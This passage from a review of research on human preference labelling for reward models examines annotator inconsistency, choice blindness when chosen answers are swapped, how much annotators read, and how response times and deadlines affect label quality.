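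Kirk and colleagues had run their own check on another set of 44 cases in which a participant rated identical answers to the same prompt, mostly because two related models had produced the same text. The median difference between a participant's scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different participants rated an identical answer to the same prompt, their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Scores therefore varied far more between participants than within one participant's ratings. But participants could usually see the duplicates together, so this check doesn't test whether an opinion lasts either.

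### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The other dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful), imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each. These ratings are not preference labels, because there were no answers to compare. Their advantage is that everyone rated every prompt, in random order, in a task that took a median of 65 minutes.

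No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared individual annotators' ratings across seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings. In 240 of the 673 comparisons (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

Many of these 240 are not inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because in four of the seven pairs the researchers expected one prompt to get the higher rating. In one such pair, the first prompt asks how a school records its pupils' grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps on them. An annotator who rates the second 20 points more harmful has made the distinction the researchers hoped for, but still counts towards the 240. The appendix implies that about 106 of the 240 are of this kind, and leaving them out reduces the rate from over a third to about a fifth.

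The remaining three pairs are a better test because each contains the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

On the reactor pair, 24.2% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two wordings. The average rating also differed, at 79.6 for the wording about ignoring alarms and 64.7 for the one about maximizing power output. Annotators as a group found the first more worrying, which is a systematic effect of wording unless they thought the two requests differed in substance.

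By contrast, on a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual shifts almost cancelled out. Noise would produce this pattern, although some annotators may have had reasons for trusting one of the two imaginary askers more. The third pair is about where Goldman Sachs executives went to university and what they studied. Nearly everyone put both versions close to zero, and only 5% moved by more than 30 points.

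In the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of comparisons also reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One annotator rated a request for a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Those ratings are easier to explain by a moment's inattention than by any moral view.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

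inconsistency = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

A value near 1 means that ratings for prompts on one theme vary as much as ratings for prompts picked at random. The researchers treat lower values as a sign of more stable preferences.

But prompts on one theme ought to get different ratings, because Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected prompts from across this range. An annotator who rates a harmless question about privacy differently from a plan to spy on someone will therefore look less consistent than one who gives every prompt on the subject an 80.

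People who rate everything near the top of the scale pose a related problem because their scores can't differ much. The researchers' formula partly addresses this by comparing each annotator with her own ratings, so someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 gets a value near 1 and doesn't look more consistent because of her narrow range. In a separate check on pairs of similar prompts, the researchers replaced the 15-point cutoff with one based on how much each annotator's scores usually differed. The rate of inconsistency in a wider set of PluriHarms pairs fell from 37.3% to 31.0% with a cutoff of one standard deviation, and to 14.7% with a cutoff of two.

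Neither correction covers an annotator who uses the whole scale for most subjects but rates everything about child safety between 95 and 100. She gets a very low inconsistency value on that theme whether she weighed each prompt or just reacted to the topic. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and across all annotators inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. But strict annotators have less room to vary on grave subjects, which could produce some of that correlation even if their judgements were no more stable than anyone else's.

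The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce from the details. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is only 11.3%, but adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from.

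This filter removes the more lenient half of the crowd, which would change the verdict on borderline prompts even if every annotator were perfectly stable. So the simulation shows that the verdict depends on which annotators a developer keeps, but not that instability is the reason. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain why annotators answer inconsistently. They report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and content, which mere carelessness would not explain. If annotators simply weren't paying attention, there would be no need for theories about missing or constructed preferences.

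The first part of the reply is true of PluriHarms, though limited. Li and colleagues added three hidden checks to the prompts, each telling annotators to give a rating within a certain range, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7, so they were not clicking at random for an hour.

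But three checks can't rule out short lapses. Suppose an otherwise careful annotator stops paying attention on 5% of prompts. She will still pass all three checks 86% of the time, and about 10% of her pairs will contain at least one lapse. Not every lapse would move a rating by more than 30 points, but lapses at this rate could account for a fair part of the 16.7% on equivalent prompts. The researchers report no separate figures that would show how large that part is.

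The 44 PRISM cases can't show that some kinds of content cause more inconsistency than others, because there is no comparison with the consistent cases. The shift in the average on the reactor pair is better evidence, since random lapses wouldn't shift answers so strongly towards one wording.

A few bad annotators are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. Measured inconsistency varied smoothly across people, with no separate cluster of careless annotators, and age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of this variation. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by recruiting annotators based on these traits.

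### Choosing again after three days

All of this evidence concerns ratings, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices. An annotator in a generous mood may rate both answers 20 points higher than she would have yesterday and still choose the same one. Her choice can also flip when her ratings barely change, for example if she scores two answers 71 and 70 today and 70 and 71 tomorrow. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a scale adds noise because it is more demanding to use.

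*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small October 2026 retest of actual choices. The study was about whether people like it when chatbots use remembered information about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to notes about their life and one without, and chose from five options running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

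The annotators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had originally called one answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46). When they had called it slightly better, they did so 58.6% of the time (17 of 29). With so few comparisons, this gap could easily be chance, although one would expect strong preferences to be more stable.

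These conditions should have favoured consistency. The annotators knew their own questions and what a useful answer would look like. A language model had also screened the pairs and kept those in which memory made a substantial difference, so the annotators were not choosing between nearly identical answers.

However, the 68% figure may understate how consistent participants were. Every original judgement in the retest favoured one side, but the second could be "about the same", which the researchers counted as a mismatch. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If the repeats had the same tie rate, only 10 or 11 of the 24 mismatches were reversals, and participants who picked a side the second time picked the same one about 83% of the time.

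### Instability or different preferences

A retest makes it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement between people comes from instability within each of them. As an illustration, leave ties aside and suppose that an annotator has a stable preference on every pair but chooses against it with probability e, independently each time. Her two choices match if she follows her preference both times or goes against it both times. For a match rate of 68%,

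(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives e = 0.20

She would then go against her own preference one time in five. By the same calculation, two people who shared every preference would also agree on only 68% of pairs, and two people with opposite preferences would agree on 32%.

The researchers and crowd workers at Anthropic agreed 63% of the time. If they were as unstable as the ten people in the retest, and d is the share of pairs on which their stable preferences differed, then

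0.68 × (1 − d) + 0.32 × d = 0.63, which gives d = 0.14

So the annotators would need to have different preferences on only about 14% of pairs, and they would have agreed on the other 86% if each had answered consistently.

This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tasks and the retest is tiny. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. The actual range is wider, because only ten people made the comparisons. If the match rate were 57%, instability alone would produce more disagreement than Anthropic found. If it were 78%, the two groups would need to have different preferences on about 27% of pairs to explain that disagreement. At 83%, the match rate that allows for ties, they would need to differ on about 30%.

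The 68% retest figure can't hold for every labelling job either. If two people's slips are independent, they can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so they must have agreed with themselves more than 68% of the time. Detailed instructions may have helped, or the pairs they compared may have been easier to judge.

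Annotators would also repeat 68% of their choices if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, because they would repeat all of their firm choices and half of the random ones. In that case, nearly two-thirds of the labels would be non-attitudes, and Anthropic's 63% would require opposite firm preferences on only 5% of all pairs. A third session would not help to distinguish these random choices from occasional slips, because annotators would make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs either way. Over four sessions, they would make the same choice every time on 41% of pairs with occasional slips and 44% with random choices.

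Instability also limits how well any reward model can predict labels, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents a model that predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences and describes this as approaching their own consistency of 73.9%. But when someone judges the same pair twice, a slip in either choice can cause a mismatch, whereas a model that always predicted her stable preference would be wrong only when the label it was predicting was a slip. If slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, a match rate of 73.9% implies that she goes against her stable preference about 15% of the time, so such a model could predict about 85% of her labels.

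Better estimates of annotators' consistency would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and calculate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to estimate the consistency of a crowd but not of each annotator, since someone who repeats 80% of her choices in the long run could easily score anything from 60 to 95% on 20 items. Developers would also have to give the repeated pairs to more than one person to separate instability from differences in preference.

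## Whether annotators notice when their choice is swapped

A retest checks whether people make the same choice again. Psychologists have also tested how well people keep track of a choice they made seconds earlier, by handing them the option they rejected and asking why they picked it.

### The face experiments

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. On three pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

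Participants objected at once to 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. They noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked very different, but they did notice more when they had unlimited time to look. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. When they described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed the swap.

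Participants explained choices they had not made as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of the two kinds of explanation and found very few differences. Participants sometimes praised a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. At other times they praised a feature of their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

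### Swapped answers in a labelling task

In March 2026 Wu applied the method to preference labelling. Fifty workers from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one answer and asked for a written reason. Six of these pages showed the answer the worker had chosen, and four showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other answer, so workers had to notice the swap from memory.

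Workers did not object to 91.0% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the swaps as independent although each worker saw four. 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, which fits the 11 who objected at least once plus nine who described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards.

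People catch more swaps when they already have opinions on the subject. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's answers on a paper survey of moral views. In that study, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, but according to Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. Few people already have an opinion about which of two unfamiliar chatbot replies is better.

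In one of Wu's examples, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The worker chose a hedged answer about Venus, which shines in the morning sky and which people came to associate with the Devil. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The worker praised its "specific and accurate information", even though it called Lucifer a planet, and cited the line about brightness. That line appeared only in the rejected answer, so it can't explain the worker's original choice.

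Wu sorted all 200 written reasons by what they referred to.

| What the reason refers to | Reasons | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which the displayed answer lacked |
| The swapped answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a clear list of steps, which the chosen answer lacked |
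| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Workers who raised no objection gave 111 reasons that were specific enough to trace, and 62% of those matched the original choice. Wu takes this as evidence that some workers detected the swap without being able to name it.

The sorting is less certain than it appears in the table. Language models sorted the reasons, and Wu reports a manual check. A second set of models then rechecked the reasons assigned to the swapped answer and moved 13 of them elsewhere, but did not recheck those assigned to the original answer. If those 13 had stayed, the two groups could have been almost equal in size. Wu also had 300 reasons from pages without a swap, and sorting those would have shown how often a reason seems to match the wrong answer by chance.

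The share of swaps that go unnoticed depends on what counts as noticing. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the annotator explicitly said that the page showed the wrong answer. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, also counted explanations that clearly referred to the original choice. Under that rule, up to 87 of Wu's 200 swaps would count as noticed, and the unnoticed share could fall from 91% to as little as 56.5%.

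### Why an annotator might say nothing

Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Pupil widening is a sign of surprise, and on average participants' pupils had widened at the wrong photograph even when they did not object.

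Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or the software was faulty. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. The combined estimate, that people had noticed about two-thirds of unreported swaps, therefore depends heavily on the memorable photographs. Two short answers to the same question may resemble the faces more than those photographs.

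Wu's workers had further reasons not to object to a swapped choice. To object, they had to write a complaint in the box that asked for a justification. They also needed to have had at least 95% of their earlier work approved to qualify for the study, and a worker who depends on approval may prefer to write a plausible justification rather than complain.

Trust in the experimenters also affects whether people object to a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave 77 students a face task and interrupted 53 of them with a fake Windows error. An actor then fixed the error either confidently or with obvious difficulty. On the next swap, 44% of those who had seen him struggle objected, compared with 11% of those who had seen him fix it confidently. The difference had faded by the last swap. A welcome message that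 made the researchers sound inexperienced had a smaller and equally brief effect on Prolific workers. People seem to assume at first that what they see on the page is correct.

Reluctance to complain is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, an online experiment, people still accepted outcomes they had not chosen, even after the researchers told them to look out for false ones. Wu goes further and cites *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) to rule out the wish to please the experimenter, but a sample of 50 can't rule out much. The researchers expected autistic adults to feel less social pressure, yet the 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic participants caught similar numbers of swapped faces. Both groups caught so few that a difference would have been hard to see.

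Weak memory alone does not seem to explain why people miss swaps. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them their ratings with three of them altered by three points. Participants missed 59.5% of the alterations. When they were later told that some ratings had been changed and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in about 3% of cases and came within a point of the original in 84.5%. Exact recall was slightly worse for the alterations they had missed (43% against 52%), but this difference could easily be chance.

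Some participants may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings. That would be even more encouraging for anyone who wants to train on such judgements, because it would mean that people who missed an alteration still made nearly the same judgement a second time.

### What a missed swap says about the label

Wu concludes that annotators construct preferences while labelling, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue from other evidence. Wu also thinks it doesn't matter whether workers missed a swap or noticed it and kept quiet, because the training data would contain the wrong label either way. But the workers had already chosen before the swap, so the false page didn't affect their choices. The 91% is the rate at which people left a false record of their choice uncorrected, not an error rate for labels.

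A worker with a clear preference could easily miss the swap by not rereading the page. In many of the 69 cases where the reason matched the original answer, the worker may have just typed the reason they already had in mind. Those choices had some basis in the answers, even if the worker missed the swap.

Other workers may have said nothing because they saw little difference between the two answers. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Wu's workers matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance, so many of the pairs may have been close. But the existing labels came from different people, who may have had different preferences. The two groups may also have been answering different questions, since Anthropic's annotators compared some conversations for harmfulness, while Wu's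 workers just picked the better answer.

*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* describes a direct test, a follow-up to the original face study that let people choose again with both faces in view. After accepting a swap, people became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. So a false record of a choice can change a preference, but this doesn't mean that there was no preference to begin with.

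The swaps suggest that few annotators would report a fault in labelling software that recorded the wrong answer. Such errors would also be hard to spot in the reward model. Wu randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on unseen pairs by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people choose A over B 75% of the time, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers this to 70%, so A still scores higher, but by 0.85 points instead of 1.10. Accuracy doesn't reflect this smaller gap because it measures only which answer scores higher. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps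 left it mostly intact. This is surprising because labels on true near-ties are already close to random, so reversing them should change little. Perhaps many of the pairs that the model scored as close were not close for people.

### What a written reason can prove

Some developers collect written reasons partly to check the labels. The "morning star" justification would probably pass such a check, since it is fluent and specific and cites the text. Wu found that reasons given after unnoticed swaps resembled genuine ones in length and writing time. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a reason produced the choice just because it is convincing.

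Only 42 of the 200 clearly drew on the swapped answer, so this doesn't mean that most reasons are invented. Some of those workers may also have come to like the swapped answer once they read it on its own. Their reasons would sincerely describe what they now preferred, but not why they had clicked on the other answer.

As Wu acknowledges, professional labelling tools often keep both answers on the screen, which should make it easier for annotators to write about the one they chose. Their written reasons can still leave out what decided the choice. Wu cites a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist. An annotator who favours an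 answer because it is on the right could also sincerely write that it was clearer.

An annotator's stated reasons are better evidence of how carefully they worked than of why they chose an answer. A reason that misdescribes an answer shows careless reading, and one that praises a false claim shows that the annotator missed an error. Over a third of the reasons in Wu's study were generic, and a generic reason doesn't show that the annotator read the answers. To test whether stated reasons are the real ones, researchers need many labels so they can compare what annotators say they value with the features that predict their choices.

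NVIDIA's annotators explain their helpfulness ratings before they choose between the answers, so they can't be justifying a choice they have already recorded. But having to explain a rating may change which answer an annotator chooses.

Asking annotators about their motives has the same problem. An annotator who says she picked the plain answer so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to joke may have had that motive when she chose, or she may have thought of it only when asked.

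## How much annotators read, and what hurry does

Annotators' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached a choice, so some researchers record what annotators do before they click. A log of which words an annotator looked at, and for how long, doesn't depend on the annotator's memory or wish to seem careful.

### Which words annotators look at

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected such a log for preference labels and named the dataset PreferRead. They blurred all the text on a labelling page except a small patch around the mouse pointer, so annotators had to run the pointer along the lines to read them. The software recorded how long the pointer rested on each word. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, leaving out the longest tenth. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words.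 Three people judged each pair. The 300 annotators came from Prolific and received $3 each for a tutorial and ten pairs.

A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, annotators read 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of the words in the answers. They ignored less of the text than these figures suggest, since readers pass quickly over words like "the". Annotators rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the answer they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). These counts must use a stricter definition of skipping, because 55% coverage would leave about 60 unread words in an average answer.

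In 54% of cases, annotators went back to a part of the page they had already read. They returned to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. If the button for choosing an answer was close to its text, the pointer may have only passed over the text on its way to the button in some of these visits, although the researchers ignored visits shorter than a second.

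Some annotators seem to have skipped part of the page. Reading the prompt and both answers once takes two moves between parts, and each return to a part adds at least one more. The re-reading rates add up to 0.9 returns per case, so annotators who looked at everything would have averaged at least 2.9 moves, but the reported average is 2.47. Unless the researchers counted repeated moves between the same two parts only once, annotators must have spent less than a second on at least one part in at least a fifth of the cases.

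A reading log can also show that a strange label was not an oversight. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The first answer included an off-topic remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, while the second suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. One annotator chose the first answer after her pointer had lingered on the mayonnaise remark. Someone who saw only the label might assume that she hadn't read the answer.

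The annotators didn't favour either side of the screen. With about 2,900 labels, the test would probably have detected a bias as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators picked the second answer in 53% of the pairs with a winner, but it could have missed a bias of one percentage point.

Annotators who had to uncover the text word by word did not agree unusually often. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to two annotators agreeing on about 62% of pairs. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, close to Anthropic's own figure of 63%.

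### What partial reading does to a label

An annotator who stops reading early is satisficing, but this is often harmless. If one answer misunderstands the question in its first sentence, reading the rest is unlikely to change her label.

An annotator who skips the endings of answers sincerely picks the one that looked better as far as she read. Her labels will therefore be systematically biased towards answers with strong openings, even when those answers go wrong later.

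De Langis and colleagues found no sign that skipping reduced agreement. Annotators who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. But two people who both stop halfway can agree based on the first halves, so this is weak evidence about whether skipping reduces accuracy. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers.

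The logs also don't show whether annotators skipped part of an answer because they had already rejected it, or rejected it because they missed merits in the part they skipped. To find out, researchers could move a serious flaw from the first paragraph of an answer to the last and see how many more annotators choose that answer.

PreferRead may understate how much annotators skip when they compare answers from current chatbots, because its answers were shorter. They averaged about 136 words, whereas those in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, or roughly 280 words. The mouse-tracking interface could also have increased or reduced skipping. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the tracking. Seven disliked it because it slowed them down, which gives people a reason to skip. Eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate, which should make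 them skip less.

Eye-tracking avoids this problem but requires a laboratory. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they compared answers from a public dataset, and also found that people read chosen and rejected answers differently. These participants all had at least a master's degree, could decline up to 15 of 45 prompts if they lacked the background knowledge, and rated each answer on its own before choosing. The researchers had also picked the two most contrasting answers to each prompt. Paid crowd workers face harder choices and have less reason to take care over them.

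### Quick and slow labels

Speed is an unreliable measure of care because it also depends on how difficult the pair is. Annotators can be quick because they hardly looked or because one response was obviously better, and slow because they were careful or because the pair was hard to judge.

In PreferRead, annotators who disagreed with each other had read the answers more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Difficult pairs would explain this simply, since they both slow people down and divide them. If slow reading mainly reflected care, slower readers should agree more often. Yet annotators who re-read something were more likely to agree. Annotators may return once to their chosen answer when they are confident and switch repeatedly when they are in doubt.

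The difference in speed is far too small for judging individual labels. The reported test result implies that a pair of annotators who disagreed would be slower than a pair who agreed only about 53% of the time. De Langis and colleagues propose flagging abnormally fast labels as possibly low-quality, which may work for extreme cases. Applying the same rule to moderately fast labels would mostly remove easy comparisons.

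Slow answers are also worse in image labelling. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) re-examined a dataset in which crowd workers sorted small pictures into categories such as frog and truck, with no time limit. Of the roughly 2,500 workers, 95% spent longer on average on the pictures they got wrong. This does not mean that they should have taken less care.

### Near-ties and missed differences

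Labels alone have the same ambiguity. When annotators split almost evenly on a pair, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both cases with one formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × quality gap

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. The quality gap is the difference the annotator would see if she considered everything relevant. Attention scales this gap, as the commitment number does in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, but it can vary from pair to pair. The default covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as a habit of picking the left-hand answer.

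Suppose the default is 0. A gap of 0.5 seen with attention of 1 gives log-odds of 0.5, so annotators choose the better answer 62% of the time. A gap of 2 seen with attention of 0.25 also gives 62%. A reward model will learn a gap of 0.5 in both cases.

This matters more when attention varies between pairs, because the ranking can then come out wrong. If attention were equally low everywhere, all the gaps would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay the same. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With one choice of numbers, it works out as follows.

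| Pair | Quality gap | Attention | Log-odds | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these labels are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. B's advantage over C is easy to see, so B wins that comparison by a large margin, which raises its score. A's advantages are real but subtle, so they add little to its score.

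Low attention also makes labels less informative. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better. For a gap of 1 between the answers and a 5% risk of error, the bound is 4 labels when attention is 1 and 82 when it is 0.2. When attention is 0, no number of labels is enough.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, which are real preference labels. In the table, A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 1.0, so A should beat C by 1.2, but it beats C by only 0.2. Xing used about 15,000 decisive votes on 32 chatbots to measure how much of the variation in the log-odds consisted of mismatches like this. The share was 4.2%, while the share expected from sampling noise alone was 2.5%, and noise would rarely produce a share as high as 4.2%.

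This is further evidence that single scores don't fit the Arena votes perfectly, but we can learn little from it about attention. The votes come from many people and prompts, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them can create the same mismatches. The excess was also no longer statistically significant when ties counted as half a win for each side. The most direct evidence for the formula comes from a much simpler task.

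### What response times can add

In that task, 25 people made nearly 32,000 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap for every choice. The same gap affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as much as the least sensitive participant's, which could reflect eyesight as well as attention.

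A single choice gave some information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. Response times varied with the size of the gap, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. But one response time gave only 0.035 bits of information about the gap, while identifying one of four gap sizes can take up to 2 bits. Participants also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have looked at it longer because they were already leaning towards it.

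*Attention Limited Reward Learning* recommends recording response times as a way to tell near-ties from differences that annotators missed. Whether they can do this depends on how people decide. Psychologists often use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until the total is large enough to favour one option. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies it to preference labels. After time t, the annotator's evidence is

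S(t) = (score of A − score of B) × t + random movement

She chooses A if S reaches +½ first and B if it reaches −½ first. With these boundaries, the probability of choosing A exactly matches the Bradley-Terry formula. The model also predicts her average decision time, which in the model's own units is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.23 when they differ by 1 and 0.12 when they differ by 4.

An annotator in a hurry settles for less evidence, which the model represents by moving the boundaries closer together. If her boundaries are half as far apart as a patient annotator's, she will choose the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 2, just as the patient annotator would when the gap is 1. Their labels look the same, but she takes a quarter of the time, so response times can distinguish haste from a near-tie.

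They can't do so if the annotator reads at a normal pace but overlooks half of what matters. She then accumulates evidence half as fast, so her choices and response times when the gap is 2 look exactly like those of an attentive annotator when the gap is 1. The participants comparing tilted bars could see everything relevant at a glance, but an annotator can miss a subtle flaw in a long answer. If she never notices it, she has no reason to slow down.

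*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how a developer can also use response times to estimate the average preference of a crowd whose members want different things, without knowing who gave which label. The method assumes that everyone has the same decision boundaries, meaning that they need the same amount of evidence before choosing, but a paid crowd of hurried and careful workers would not. The time before a label also includes reading, so long answers would look like close decisions unless the developer corrected for length. Standard preference datasets don't currently record response times.

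### Deadlines and pay

Some raters work under time limits. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed people who rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. Its report, which *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces, describes a rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months into the job. She then had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. An earlier Bloomberg investigation, which Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarizes, found that people rating Gemini's predecessor, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes.

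At the pace of PreferRead's annotators, reading a 500-word response takes nearly three minutes. A 15-minute limit would leave about 12 minutes to check and rate it. A three-minute limit would leave almost no time, although Bard's raters may have had shorter texts.

These reports rely on what a small number of workers told journalists, and they describe workers rating individual responses rather than choosing between two. Google also disputes that the ratings train its models. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, it said they help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Still, the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity showed that complaints about deadlines are common among data workers.

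GlobalLogic paid its raters $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism, so the pressure on them came from the timer. On crowdsourcing sites, it usually comes from the pay. Lim and colleagues note that a flat rate per task is the default on Mechanical Turk, and that researchers set it by estimating how long the task will take. In one study the estimate was too high and workers were paid 168% more than necessary, while in another they were paid 16% less than the intended hourly wage. Workers paid a flat rate earn more per hour if they work faster. Someone who finished PreferRead's tutorial and ten pairs in 12 minutes earned the equivalent of $15 an hour, and someone who took 20 minutes earned $9.

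A minimum time removes the reward for rushing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), users who judged chatbot answers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the task, though they could still spend that time looking at something else.

### What a time limit does to accuracy

Lim and colleagues tested time limits in an experiment that used image labels instead of preferences. They trained 30 Prolific workers to recognize ten dog breeds and showed each worker 250 photographs. One group of ten saw each photograph for a tenth of a second, another for one second, and the last for two and a half seconds. Workers could then take as long as they liked to choose a breed.

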